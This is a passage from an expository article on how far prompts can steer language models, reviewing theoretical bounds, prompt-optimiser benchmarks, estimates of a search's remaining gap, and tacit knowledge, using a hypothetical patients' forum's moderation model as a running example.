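The number of examples that a prompt can fix therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. How many output tokens each prompt token can fix depends on L, the largest factor by which the network magnifies a change in its input. If the permitted error is a thirtieth of the largest vector, the formula gives about eight output tokens per prompt token when L is one million, and about 100 when L is 10¹⁰⁰. Even at the smaller L, a 500-token prompt could fix thousands of output tokens, far more than the forum's 1,000 one-word development decisions require.

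Meyer and colleagues also prove that no prompt, however long, can exceed a certain total, and they present this as an explanation of why models handle very long inputs badly. Using BERT's vectors, taking L as only 1 and ignoring a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, that total is more than 10^1,300 examples. So something else must cause the trouble models have with inputs of a few hundred thousand tokens.

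*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives more informative evidence about trained models, using small networks trained to predict the tosses of coins with varying biases. A soft prompt could make a network predict as well as possible for one coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but not for a mixture of two coins. Some methods that change the weights did succeed on the mixture. This is partly because each toss in a prompt is evidence about the coin's bias, so a long run of tosses narrows the possibilities to a single value. No run of tosses can narrow them to exactly two values, because the network learned to treat every bias in between as possible.

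Ordinary tokens did worse than the soft prompt. In an exhaustive test, no sequence of six tokens made the network optimal even for the single coin, presumably because six tosses are too few to pin down a bias. If language models work in a similar way, a prompt can only select among the possibilities that training left open. The coin networks are tiny, though, and an instruction in English can combine known ideas in ways that a run of tosses cannot.

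### Counting text prompts

The number of possible strings of a given length limits what a prompt can specify, regardless of how transformers work. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, where a bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question. Suppose the forum wants a single prompt to reproduce 1,000 yes/no decisions that follow no pattern. There are 2^1,000 possible sets of decisions, and each needs its own prompt, which takes 1,000 bits, or about 60 tokens. With fewer tokens, there would be fewer prompts than sets of decisions, so for any model, some sets would have no prompt that reproduces them.

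This count is rarely the limit that matters, since prompts are usually much longer. A 500-token policy can hold up to 8,300 bits. English uses only a small part of that capacity, but even at 2 bits per token the policy would hold 1,000 bits. The forum also does not need the prompt to match every decision. Matching 88% of 1,000 patternless decisions takes about 470 bits, or 28 tokens at full capacity. Moderators' decisions also follow patterns, so a short rule such as "remove posts that advertise a product" settles any number of cases.

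Counting the possible strings can prove that a prompt is too short, but not that a suitable one exists. The model may respond in the same way to nearly all of the 10^2,500 strings of 500 tokens, and it may be that none of its responses match the forum's decisions.

### What the theory of text prompts adds

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts made of ordinary tokens, called hard prompts. It proves, as its main negative result, that for some sets of questions no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with small error if the prompt's length is at most a fixed power of the answers' length. Long answers need long prompts, but the paper constructs two questions that the network distinguishes less and less as the prompt gets longer.

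A forum that wants one-word verdicts is in a better position. Yu and colleagues prove that when answers have a maximum length, for almost any list of questions there is a transformer that text prompts can lead to any answers. As in the soft-prompt proofs, the transformer is designed for the purpose, here with the list of questions known in advance. Their negative result does not contradict the positive ones, because those use soft prompts or specially built networks.

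Yu and colleagues also show that if the answer is far longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades as the answer goes on, and the average error per token ends up close to what it would have been with no prompt. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the network gives nearly the same response to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon" and conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts", meaning that lengthening a prompt does not keep improving results the way adding training data does.

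Both results hold for every transformer, but only beyond some length that depends on the network, and Yu and colleagues do not estimate that length for any real model. A trained model can learn to give the user's question much more weight than the surrounding text, which would make that length much greater. A moderation policy of a few hundred tokens and a post of similar length are far from either extreme.

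Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. The proof translates logic puzzles into transformers, so it concerns the hardest networks that anyone could devise, and prompts for a particular trained model may be much easier to find. But the result leaves little hope for a simple general test of whether any prompt would make a given model meet a given target.

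Finally, they prove how many examples are needed to be sure that a prompt's results on them will carry over to new cases, a number that grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The guarantee is very cautious. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the forum would need about 19 million decisions to be 95% sure that every 500-token prompt scores within five points of its long-run accuracy. For one prompt chosen in advance, the 1,000 held-out decisions already give a margin of 2.6 points. The guarantee requires far more decisions because it must cover every prompt an optimiser might pick after seeing the examples, including prompts that memorise them. For some specially built networks, a prompt of about 430 tokens can fit 1,000 decisions perfectly and fail on nearly everything else.

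### Two floors under the error

In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) treat prompting as communication. The user describes a task in words, and the system interprets them and carries out the task it has understood. They prove that the error has two lower bounds, one from information that does not get through and one from outputs that the system will not produce. More training data cannot reduce either bound.

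The information floor applies to a set of K different tasks that are equally likely. Let B be the number of bits about the task that survive the wording and the interpretation. The average error is then at least

α δ [1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K]

where α is how often the user's task comes from this set and δ is the least cost of treating two of the tasks as one. With 1,024 tasks, log₂ K is 10. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket is 0.5, so the error is at least half of αδ. If 9 bits or more get through, the floor disappears.

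Their main illustration is a patient who reports pain to a language model. The true severity, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the patient can only give a whole number from 1 to 10. A patient who says 7 has a severity between 0.6 and 0.7, so the model's best guess is the midpoint, 0.65. Because the severity is spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, the average squared error of this guess is 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200.

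Mguni and colleagues measure the error with the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the ideal ones and grows as they separate. The ideal prediction is a bell curve centred on θ, with a variance σ² that stands for biological uncertainty. The model's prediction is a bell curve of the same width, centred on its guess μ. For two such curves the divergence is

(θ − μ)² / (2σ²)

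Substituting the average squared distance gives (1/1,200) / (2σ²) = 1/(2,400σ²). This is above zero however good the model is, because patients with severities of 0.61 and 0.69 send the same message.

The arithmetic is right, but the floor comes from the ten-point scale and not from language. If σ is 0.1, the floor is about 0.04, and a scale from 1 to 100 would make it 100 times smaller. The patient could also write that the pain is worse than yesterday and keeps her awake. Mguni and colleagues accept that a richer channel lowers the floor, but they argue that ambiguity, rewriting and safety filters keep B small however long the prompt is. Their argument depends on B being small, but they do not measure it for any model. B also counts only what survives the model's interpretation, so a better model could raise it without any change to the prompt.

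The moderators are better placed than the patient because they have the same rules in mind for every post and can add to the prompt whenever they notice that the model has misunderstood. Information could still fail to reach the model if they can't say what they are looking for.

The floor from withheld outputs applies when training or safety rules restrict what the system may answer. Mguni and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the chance that a patient needs urgent care but may not go above a fixed cap. Suppose that the right probability is 90% and the cap is 60%. The divergence is then

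0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

and if this happens in a fifth of cases, the average error is at least 0.045. The system may understand the task perfectly and still do no better. For the patients' forum, a comparable cap might apply to the probability of "keep" on posts that compare drug doses.

A floor of this kind does not necessarily change any decisions. If a system treats anything over 50% as urgent, it still makes the correct choice when it gives 60% where 90% is right, but a cap of 40% would reverse that choice. The cap may also depend on the prompt. The theorem lets the set of permitted answers vary with the context, and the example mentions caps that apply in a "conservative policy mode". The theorem therefore gives a floor for each way of prompting, and a different prompt might have a lower floor. It would establish a prompt ceiling only if the moderators knew that every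 prompt leaves the cap in place, and they would need experiments to find that out.

### Comparing a trained prompter with a retrained model

The forum would also like to know how much it loses by prompting a model that it can't retrain. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, compare two systems. In one, developers fine-tune the model to earn a high reward, a score that stands for people's preferences. In the other, the model stays frozen, and a smaller language model, the prompter, learns to rewrite each user's request before the frozen model sees it. They prove that

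gap ≤ r (D₁ + D₂) − λK

The gap is the retrained model's average reward minus that of the frozen model with its prompter, and r is the largest possible reward. D₁ is the total variation distance between the answers of the retrained and frozen models. D₂ is how much the frozen model's answers change when the prompter, before its training, rewrites the request. K is the KL divergence between the prompter after training and before it, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages this divergence.

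Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, D₁ is 0.3, D₂ is 0.1 and λK is 0.05. The gap is then at most 0.35, but it could also be 0.01. The prompter could even do better than the retrained model, because retraining also penalises departures from the original model. Trivedi and colleagues describe D₁ as the intrinsic difficulty of matching retraining with prompts, but D₁ is a term in an upper bound, so a large D₁ does not imply a large gap. Proving that prompting must fall short would require a lower bound, which they leave to future work.

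The experiments are encouraging but small. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 requests from each of three datasets. Across twelve combinations of models and data, answers produced with the prompter won 46% to 67% of comparisons, and answers from the frozen model alone won 23% to 46%. The two tied in one combination.

A prompter also has an advantage over a fixed policy because it sees each request before writing. If it could work out the right decision on a forum post, it could simply tell the frozen model what to answer. The combined system would then be limited by what the prompter understands. So even a lower bound for this arrangement would not apply to the forum's single prompt, which has to serve every post.

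### Internal states that no prompt produces

The broadest claim about prompts comes from research on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt can put the model into the same state without steering. "Non-surjective" means that prompts cannot produce every possible state.

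There are finitely many prompts that fit into a model's input, so they produce finitely many states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points would land on another only by an extraordinary coincidence. Mishra and colleagues prove that the coincidence has probability zero for three kinds of steering vector:

- vectors drawn at random
- vectors calculated in the usual way, as the average state on one set of prompts minus the average state on a contrasting set
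- vectors chosen deliberately to hit a state that some other prompt produces, which succeed at one token but miss at the next

The proofs assume random starting weights, ordinary training, a smooth function inside each layer and exact arithmetic, so they don't cover the rounding that real computers do.

They also tried to match states in practice, using small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and a method called SipIt, which recovers a prompt from a model's internal states. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On ordinary states it recovered the original prompts. On steered states it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token came close. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got back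 the original prompt, which produced the model's usual behaviour rather than the steered behaviour. SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so a longer prompt might have come closer.

Mishra and colleagues go further in one caption, writing that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This does not follow from their proof, which builds on an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same internal state. Adding a comma to a prompt therefore changes the state, but models often give the same answer with and without the comma. If the same behaviour required the same state, no two prompts could produce the same behaviour.

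The theorem concerns exact equality, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Many different states can also lead to the same output. The forum's model decides by comparing the probabilities of "keep" and "remove", and "remove" has the higher probability across a very large region of states. Suppose steering raised the probability of "remove" on an advertisement to 93%, and a better prompt raised it to 92% through a quite different state. The moderators would see the same decision. This would also hold for other posts if the prompt moved the model's answers in the right direction on each of them, and the theorem does not rule out such a prompt.

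## Whether the search for a prompt has been exhausted

The theorems don't establish whether a better prompt exists for the moderators' model, so the moderators have to search for one. Prompt optimisers usually raise the score quickly at first, then more slowly, until it stops rising. This plateau shows only that one program, with one starting prompt and one budget, has run out of improvements it can find, so the prompt ceiling may be higher. The more often a different search on the same model and task does better, the weaker a plateau is as evidence that the ceiling has been reached.

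### Searches that stopped too early

*GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser that trains a small language model to write prompts. The model learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which is the number of training examples answered correctly with that prompt multiplied by how plausible the prompt is as text. This keeps the search spread over several promising kinds of prompt. The optimiser also stores every prompt it has tested and reuses the results in later training. To generate each new prompt, the model is given two random earlier prompts and one of the best.

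On six reasoning tasks with GPT-4.1, hand-written prompts averaged 71.2%. StablePrompt, an earlier optimiser that also trains a prompt writer, reached 72.3%, while GEPA reached 76.8% and GFlowPO 77.5%. StablePrompt therefore stopped about five points below what the model could reach with a better prompt, much as ESPO stopped short in Yang and Li's test on GPT-6. The 0.7-point difference between GEPA and GFlowPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Two quite different searches therefore reached about the same accuracy, which is better evidence of a limit than either plateau alone.

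No optimiser was reliably the best. Cho and colleagues also ran seven of them on 19 reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. GFlowPO had the highest average, but another optimiser beat it on ten tasks. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, final scores ranged from 70.3% to 90.0%, with GEPA the best and GFlowPO at 83.7%. Many of the other differences were only a point or two and could be noise.

The same optimiser can reach very different scores when it is run again. Spangher and colleagues ran GEPA three times on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, allowing about 16,700 runs of the model each time. The searches ended at 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2%. The same model scored 64.3% with a prompt from Spangher and colleagues' own method, so a team that had seen only one of the two lower GEPA results might have reported a ceiling of about 40% that was far too low.

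Hand-written prompts sometimes beat optimised ones too. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, measured whether a model's advice to users expresses the values that the model says it would encourage. They compared their own prompts for GPT-4o mini with prompts from the optimiser MIPROv2. Their prompts did better when the model answered immediately and equally well when it reasoned first. The best score any prompt can reach must be at least as high as the best hand-written prompt's score, so MIPROv2 had not found the best prompt for immediate answers.

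### Forty-five prompts for a mathematics contest

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) gives the clearest description of a plateau. Cázares spent five weeks writing more than 45 prompts for a contest in which a model must decide whether every magma that obeys one equation also obeys another. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one. With no guidance, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, got 59.75% of 400 hard problems right. It was biased toward "yes", correctly identifying 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. Cázares's best prompt scored 79.25%, and he concludes that prompts for this model level off at 71% to 79%.

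That range comes from two prompts, the only ones Cázares tested on all 400 problems. He tested most of the others on 50, where the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The better of the two was among the last he wrote and scored 7.5 points higher than the other. He attributes the gain mainly to having the model check for a simple kind of "yes" before it looked through a table of counterexamples. The search was still making gains of that size in its last weeks, so it had probably not levelled off.

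Cázares also reports that merging two good prompts averages their strengths. One parent found 58.3% of the true implications and 84.6% of the false ones, and the other found 79.2% and 65.4%. The merged prompt found 70.8% and 76.9%, close to the average on both. But these figures come from 50 problems, so the merged prompt differed from each parent by only two or three problems of each kind. On all 400 problems it found 78.5% and 65.4%, close to the second parent's scores above. He argues that a fixed text can't make a model choose the right strategy for each problem. That may be true, but this experiment is weak support for it.

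Other entrants' prompts for the same model show how much a score depends on the test set. One prompt scored 99.0% on a set of problems on which Cázares's two best prompts scored 41.0% and 48.0%, but only 56.3% on another set. A second entrant named his prompt "hard3_overfitted", and it scored 81.3% on the set in its name and 51.0% on the other. Only one of the 13 entries scored on both sets exceeded 65% on each. Spangher and colleagues point out that the highest possible score on a test with fixed answers is 100%, since a prompt could contain all the answers. The limit that matters to a community is the highest score a prompt can reach on new cases.

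Cázares's best prompt also did badly on the contest's official test, scoring 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% the model got with no guidance. His simpler prompt scored 65.3%. He attributes the drop to a different mix of problems, but the official runs also used another provider and a longer output limit. The official sample may have had only 20 problems, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

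An earlier prompt failed for a clearer reason. Cázares developed it on a set where 65% of the answers were "no", and it included a rule to answer "no" to a whole class of equations. It scored 78.3% on that set and 60.0% on a balanced one. The invented patients' forum has the opposite mismatch, because half of its 2,000 sample decisions are removals while most posts on a real forum are probably fine. A prompt tuned on the sample could therefore remove too many posts.

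In the contest, Gemma 4 31B scored 50% with Cázares's best prompt when he capped its output at 2,048 tokens, because it ran out of tokens while checking counterexamples and defaulted to "yes" every time. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, it scored 85% on 20 problems. A second provider turned off the model's reasoning, and the result was much the same as with the low cap. Yang and Li's 150-token cap had a similar effect in their tests. Anyone who sees a plateau should first check whether the answers are complete, because rewording the prompt won't help if they are cut off.

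### Estimating what the search has missed

A plateau would be stronger evidence if we could estimate how much the search had left undiscovered. Spangher and colleagues propose a way to do this, which they call ε-estimation. The ε is the gap between the best prompt found and the best one their kind of search could eventually find. It works in four steps:

1. Collect fragments. A language model proposes short instructions, such as "no filler words", and the program extracts others from the changes that GEPA made to its prompts. It cuts everything into pieces of 25 to 400 characters, adds each piece to the starting prompt, and records the change in score on 100 examples.
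2. Assemble a prompt. Beginning with the most helpful fragment, the program adds one at a time, up to 48, and keeps the length that scored best. It then deletes any fragment whose removal costs nothing and tries the skipped ones again. If the result does not beat the starting prompt on separate examples, it returns the starting prompt.
3. Estimate how many fragments are missing. The program counts how often separate rounds of collection produced the same fragment.
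4. Estimate what the missing fragments are worth. It fits a curve to the score as the prompt grew and extends it to the estimated total number of fragments.

The third step borrows a method from ecology called capture–recapture. A biologist who catches most species only once has probably missed many others, while one who keeps catching the same species has probably seen nearly all of them. If S is the number of different fragments found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice, the estimated total is

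N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If the program has found 40 fragments, 12 of them once and 10 twice, then N = 40 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 11) = 46, so about six are missing. If it had found 30 of the 40 once and only four twice, N would be 40 + (30 × 29)/(2 × 5) = 127, and most fragments would still be undiscovered. The formula tends to underestimate the total.

For the fourth step, one of the curves that Spangher and colleagues use is

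V(k) = a − b/kᶜ

where V(k) is the score with k fragments and a is the level that the curve approaches. The estimated gap is ε = V(N) − V(S). Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted curve is 0.80 − 0.30/√k. With 40 fragments it gives 0.753 and with 46 it gives 0.756, so the six missing fragments are worth about 0.3 points. With unlimited fragments the score would approach 0.80, which is 4.7 points above the present one. A small estimated gap therefore depends on the estimate of 46 being about right.

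### How well the method does

Spangher and colleagues compared their method with GEPA and MIPROv2 on the six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues had used, also with Qwen3-8B. They gave GEPA at least as many runs of the model as their own method used. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the difference from GEPA with its 95% interval:

| Benchmark | GEPA | MIPROv2 | ε-estimation | Lead over GEPA |
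|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.7 | 43.5 | 64.3 | 7.7 (4.5 to 10.9) |
| HoVer | 49.7 | 48.7 | 56.7 | 7.1 (4.3 to 9.9) |
| PUPA | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 4.7 (1.8 to 7.6) |
| AIME | 32.3 | 27.5 | 35.7 | 3.5 (1.1 to 6.1) |
| IFBench | 41.7 | 38.2 | 44.2 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 5.3) |
| LiveBench | 69.5 | 66.1 | 71.0 | 1.6 (−1.0 to 4.3) |

The method's lead is clear on four benchmarks. On LiveBench it rejected all its fragments and returned a prompt from a short GEPA run, so that result doesn't test fragment assembly. The intervals account for chance variation in the test questions but not in the search. When Spangher and colleagues repeated the assembly twice with the same HoVer fragments, it scored about three points lower both times, though still above GEPA.

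They also checked whether a worse starting prompt explained GEPA's lower scores. They gave it their own method's starting prompt and let it use the rest of the budget, and its scores on HotpotQA and HoVer hardly changed. So GEPA had levelled off on both benchmarks about seven points below a prompt that the same model could already use.

### How far to trust the estimated gap

The estimate depends on which model proposes the fragments. On one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 when Qwen3-8B proposed them and 1,061 when a stronger model did. The estimate leaves out anything that can't be cut into short pieces, such as tone or persona. Spangher and colleagues also had to decide when two differently worded fragments count as the same. Under a strict rule, nearly every fragment was unique and the total seemed unlimited. Under a looser one, the total was about 191 for HoVer and 550 for IFBench.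 Whether a search looks nearly finished therefore depends partly on the matching rule researchers choose.

The estimate also assumes that the collection rounds are independent and similar, but removing one round at a time produced HotpotQA estimates from 159 to 498. The curve can undervalue the missing fragments because it flattens as the prompt grows. On four of the five benchmarks that Spangher and colleagues checked, fragments found only once were worth more than those found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gains were 2.7 and 0.4 points, respectively. If rare fragments are more valuable, those not yet found may be too.

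Their tests of whether fragments work better in combination were more reassuring. Combining fragments produced a gain on four benchmarks, but the gain was always smaller than the sum of the fragments' separate gains, by a factor of 2 to 9 on HotpotQA. On HoVer, they also tested 120 random pairs of fragments that had not helped individually, and none of the pairs helped. They didn't test larger groups.

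Spangher and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the early part of each search and comparing it with later scores. The median error was 1.8 points for one to three fragments ahead, 2.0 points for four to eight and 2.9 points beyond that. These errors are small, but if the curve's limit is a ceiling, later scores should almost never exceed it. Later scores exceeded the limit 27% of the time overall and 56% of the time on HoVer, compared with the researchers' target of 5%.

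Requiring the limit to be at least as high as the best score seen so far fixed most of this. When fitted to at least eight points, the corrected limit failed only 2.4% of the time for up to eight fragments ahead. But on five of the six benchmarks it now equals the best score on the curve, so the method adds nothing for undiscovered fragments there. On LiveBench, it predicts a further gain of one point. The method can therefore show that a search is still improving, but a gap near zero adds little to the observation that the curve has flattened.

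### Comparing models with prompts that nobody optimised

Most published scores come from one prompt, which may suit some models better than others. Cho and colleagues' results on six text-classification tasks show how much this can matter. The second column gives the average accuracy with a hand-written prompt, and the third gives it with prompts that GFlowPO found for each model, using Gemma-7B to write them:

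| Model | Hand-written | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 71.2 | 78.7 |
| Falcon-11B | 70.9 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4 | 78.7 |

Gemma led Llama by nearly 16 points with the hand-written prompt, but with optimised prompts the two were level and behind the other models. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemma's score with the hand-written prompt is 65.2, which would reduce its lead to about ten points, but the lead still disappears after optimisation. If the forum had chosen among these models using the hand-written scores in the table, it would have picked Gemma and rejected three that did as well or better after optimisation.

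Comparing scores across studies is even riskier. Using Qwen3-8B, Agrawal and colleagues got 91.9 with GEPA on PUPA and 55.3 with MIPROv2 on HotpotQA, while Spangher and colleagues got 63.8 and 43.5. Spangher and colleagues report that scores from the model that grades PUPA answers shifted by about 20 points between two sessions in the same month, and that identical prompts scored five or six points lower on AIME in September than in July. The forum should therefore rerun its old prompt alongside each new one instead of relying on an earlier score.

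The evidence is mixed on whether optimisation matters less as models improve. GPT-4.1 gained 6.3 points from GFlowPO, but Cho and colleagues had picked tasks on which it was not already close to perfect. Spangher and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models gained more from added fragments on HotpotQA and HoVer, though all the models were fairly small. The starting score seems to matter more than size. In a 2026 test with Claude Haiku 4.5, GEPA raised accuracy from 35.0% to 74.8% on one reading task but left it at about 90% on an instruction-following test, where the model had started at 90.8%. None of these experiments used the strongest current models. A forum that starts at 71% has plenty of room to improve, so this evidence gives it no reason to skip optimisation.

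### Requirements that the score leaves out

The Haiku test comes from *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026). The starting prompt told the model to answer in a fixed data format (a JSON object) with no other text, cite the paragraphs it had used, say when a question was unanswerable, and keep the answer within 20 words. Han and Kim tested three optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which revises a prompt using a language model's written criticism. All three were scored only on whether the answer was correct. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs, but recorded them in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

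All three optimisers did damage by those criteria. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%, but the share of answers that broke the citation rule also rose, by 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. The instructions had mostly survived, with the key phrase still in the optimised prompt in 61 of 63 cases.

Han and Kim then traced 98.4% of the new citation failures to a 200-token output cap. The optimised prompts had led the model to reason in writing before answering, and the cap had cut off many of the responses before the answer appeared. When they raised the cap to 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else, the citation, length and abstention failures nearly disappeared, and accuracy rose to 62.2% for GEPA, 54.9% for TextGrad and 63.9% for MIPROv2. MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three to the best. So a setting outside the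 prompt can also reverse a comparison of optimisers.

A format problem remained. With the higher cap, between 25.7% and 62.2% of responses put reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% for the original prompt. Software that accepts only the object would reject these responses, but more tolerant software would accept them. Responses to the original prompt had often broken the same rule in a milder way, by wrapping the object in formatting marks that a program can easily remove.

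Adding the missing requirements to the score helped only partly. When any violation made an answer count as wrong, the share of GEPA's HotpotQA answers in exactly the right format rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but accuracy fell by about six points. MIPROv2 made no progress, because the starting prompt broke the format rule so often that nearly every answer scored zero. A simpler filter, which rejected any optimised prompt that reduced compliance with any requirement, rejected all of them on HotpotQA. But Han and Kim applied it under the 200-token cap, so the rejections were partly due to truncation.

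The patients' forum could have the same problem. Suppose its prompt also asks the model to give the member a polite reason for each removal and never to repeat her medical details. If the score counts only "keep" and "remove", an optimiser could weaken those instructions, and the 77% wouldn't show it. The moderators could check for this by reading a sample of full replies from before and after optimisation, generated with the output limit they plan to use on the live forum.

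### The forum's three optimisers

The invented forum now runs two more optimisers besides GEPA. The three stop at 76%, 77% and 77% on the held-out decisions, and ε-estimation projects a best score of 78%. The margin of error on each score is about 2.6 points, so the three are indistinguishable, and 1,000 decisions are too few to confirm the projected one-point gain. The model is still about ten points below the second moderator, who agrees with 88% of past decisions.

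This is much better evidence than GEPA's plateau alone, provided that the three optimisers search in different ways. If they all use the same language model to write short instructions, they could easily miss the same prompts. Any fault in the set-up, such as a low output limit or a prompt that leaves out members' histories, would also affect all three, as well as a projection from fragments collected under the same conditions.

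The moderators can test this without much work. They can run each optimiser several times, since GEPA's three runs on HotpotQA ended as much as 16 points apart, and check that no answers are cut off. A moderator who hasn't seen the optimised prompts can write her own. They can also add something the optimisers never proposed, such as a few dozen past decisions with the reasons for them. If any of these scores well above 78%, the projection was wrong and the search should continue. If none does, the moderators have good reason to stop rewording the instructions and ask whether they can put their distinctions into words at all.

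## Whether a community's concepts can be put into words for a model

A prompt can contain only what the community's members can write down, and they may know more than that. A moderator on the patients' forum might recognise at a glance that a post is pressing a treatment on other members, yet be unable to list the signs. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called abilities like this tacit knowledge. If the forum's decisions depend on it, rewording the written rules will not make the model's decisions match them.

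The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. The description of his book on Chicago Reference defines relational tacit knowledge as things people could describe if someone made the effort, and somatic as things our bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge consists of social judgements that depend too much on context for general rules to capture. An unwritten house rule is relational, so the moderators can write it down. Knowing when a blunt reply helps a frightened patient may be collective, in which case newcomers learn it by taking part. The philosopher Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence is only about social interaction and does not show that any knowledge belongs to the collective itself.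 The forum doesn't need to settle that dispute, only to find out how much of its judgement it can convey to a model through instructions.

### The reconstruction test

Spangher and colleagues, who devised ε-estimation, also devised a test of how well a concept passes from one model to another:

1. The first model labels texts "yes" or "no" under a prompt, such as one asking whether a joke ends with a surprise.
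2. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts but not the prompt, and writes a rule that would explain the labels.
3. The first model applies that rule to texts the second model has not seen.
4. The researchers compare the new labels with those the original prompt produces on the same texts.

The match between the two sets of labels is scored by mutual information, which is zero when one set gives no clue to the other and one bit when two evenly split sets match exactly. Evenly split sets that agree on 90% of texts share 0.53 bits, and those that agree on 62% share about 0.04.

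A low score could come from a weak test rather than a difficult concept, so Spangher and colleagues also planted rules that a program can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark". How well the models recover these rules gives a realistic ceiling. They set two floors by running the test with shuffled labels on the examples, which removes the information the second model needs, and with no examples at all. They count only results above the higher floor.

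The test uses no human labels, so it can give a high score to a wrong rule that both models apply consistently. Spangher and colleagues checked it on six domains with labels derived from people's comments. Among prompts for the same concept, those with higher reconstruction scores tended to match these labels better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.68 after correction for noise. Between concepts, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. A community could therefore use the test to compare two wordings of a rule, but a low score for a concept is poor evidence that models apply it badly.

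### Three groups of concepts

Spangher and colleagues then asked which concepts become easier to convey as models grow more capable. They tested 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, on 1,270 concepts from eight domains, including jokes, fiction, peer reviews and news homepages. For each concept, they plotted the models' scores against a capability index based on 240 judgements that a program can check.

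The scores in these plots measure how closely a model's labels match the average labels of the other models, corrected for the model's own inconsistency. They are not reconstruction scores, although the main text of the paper gives that impression. If an S-shaped curve fitted the scores better than a straight line, the researchers treated the concept as having levelled off. They then compared its estimated ceiling with how well the three strongest models agreed on the planted rules, and counted the concept as limited only if even the upper end of the estimate was below that level of agreement.

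| | Already conveyed | Still improving | Levelled off too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 321 | 884 | 65 |
| Typical score of the strongest models | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Kind of concept that stands out | Features of a short passage | Structure of a whole text | Identity and social groups |
| Its share of this group, and of the other two combined | 34%, 17% | 28%, 19% | 23%, 6% |
| Example | A joke's setup and punchline | Coherence of a fictional world | Parody that captures a voice |

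The category of identity and social-group awareness covers concepts that a reader can judge only with knowledge held by a community or a person, such as the conventions of Australian humour or a comedian's persona. Its larger share among the 65 concepts that levelled off too low would be unlikely by chance (q = 0.03, a p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons). Collins's account would predict this pattern, and Spangher and colleagues interpret it that way. But only about 15 of the category's 83 concepts levelled off too low. The rest were already conveyed or still improving, so a target that involves a community's identity is not necessarily out of reach.

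The list of 65 is also unstable. A different way of calculating the capability index from the same judgements reduces it to 12, and spacing the models equally by rank increases it to 273. When Spangher and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the texts, only 15 of the 65 fell below the reference both times. Without the strongest model on each curve, the link with identity could be due to chance (q = 0.19). The figure of 884 gives little indication of where those concepts will end up, because nearly all of their curves are too far from levelling off to have a measurable ceiling.

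The 65 concepts do not stand out in the reconstruction test. With Llama-70B in both roles, they averaged 0.076 bits, almost the same as 65 matched concepts from the other groups (0.078) and more than the average of all 449 concepts in that experiment (0.043). The claim that they are hard to put into words therefore rests on how agreement between the models changes as capability increases.

### Adding examples

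People can often show what they cannot explain, so examples might convey a concept when a definition fails. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 449 concepts, including the 65, by adding four real texts to each definition, two that the first model had labelled "yes" and two it had labelled "no". The average gain was 0.006 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, and the smaller models did slightly worse than with the definition alone. On each of the two larger models, just over 40 concepts gained more than noise would explain, but only four did so on both, about as many as chance would produce.

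In another test, the second model passed on labelled examples instead of a rule. Llama-70B recovered 0.030 bits from four examples, 0.036 from 30 and 0.043 from a rule. Showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help either.

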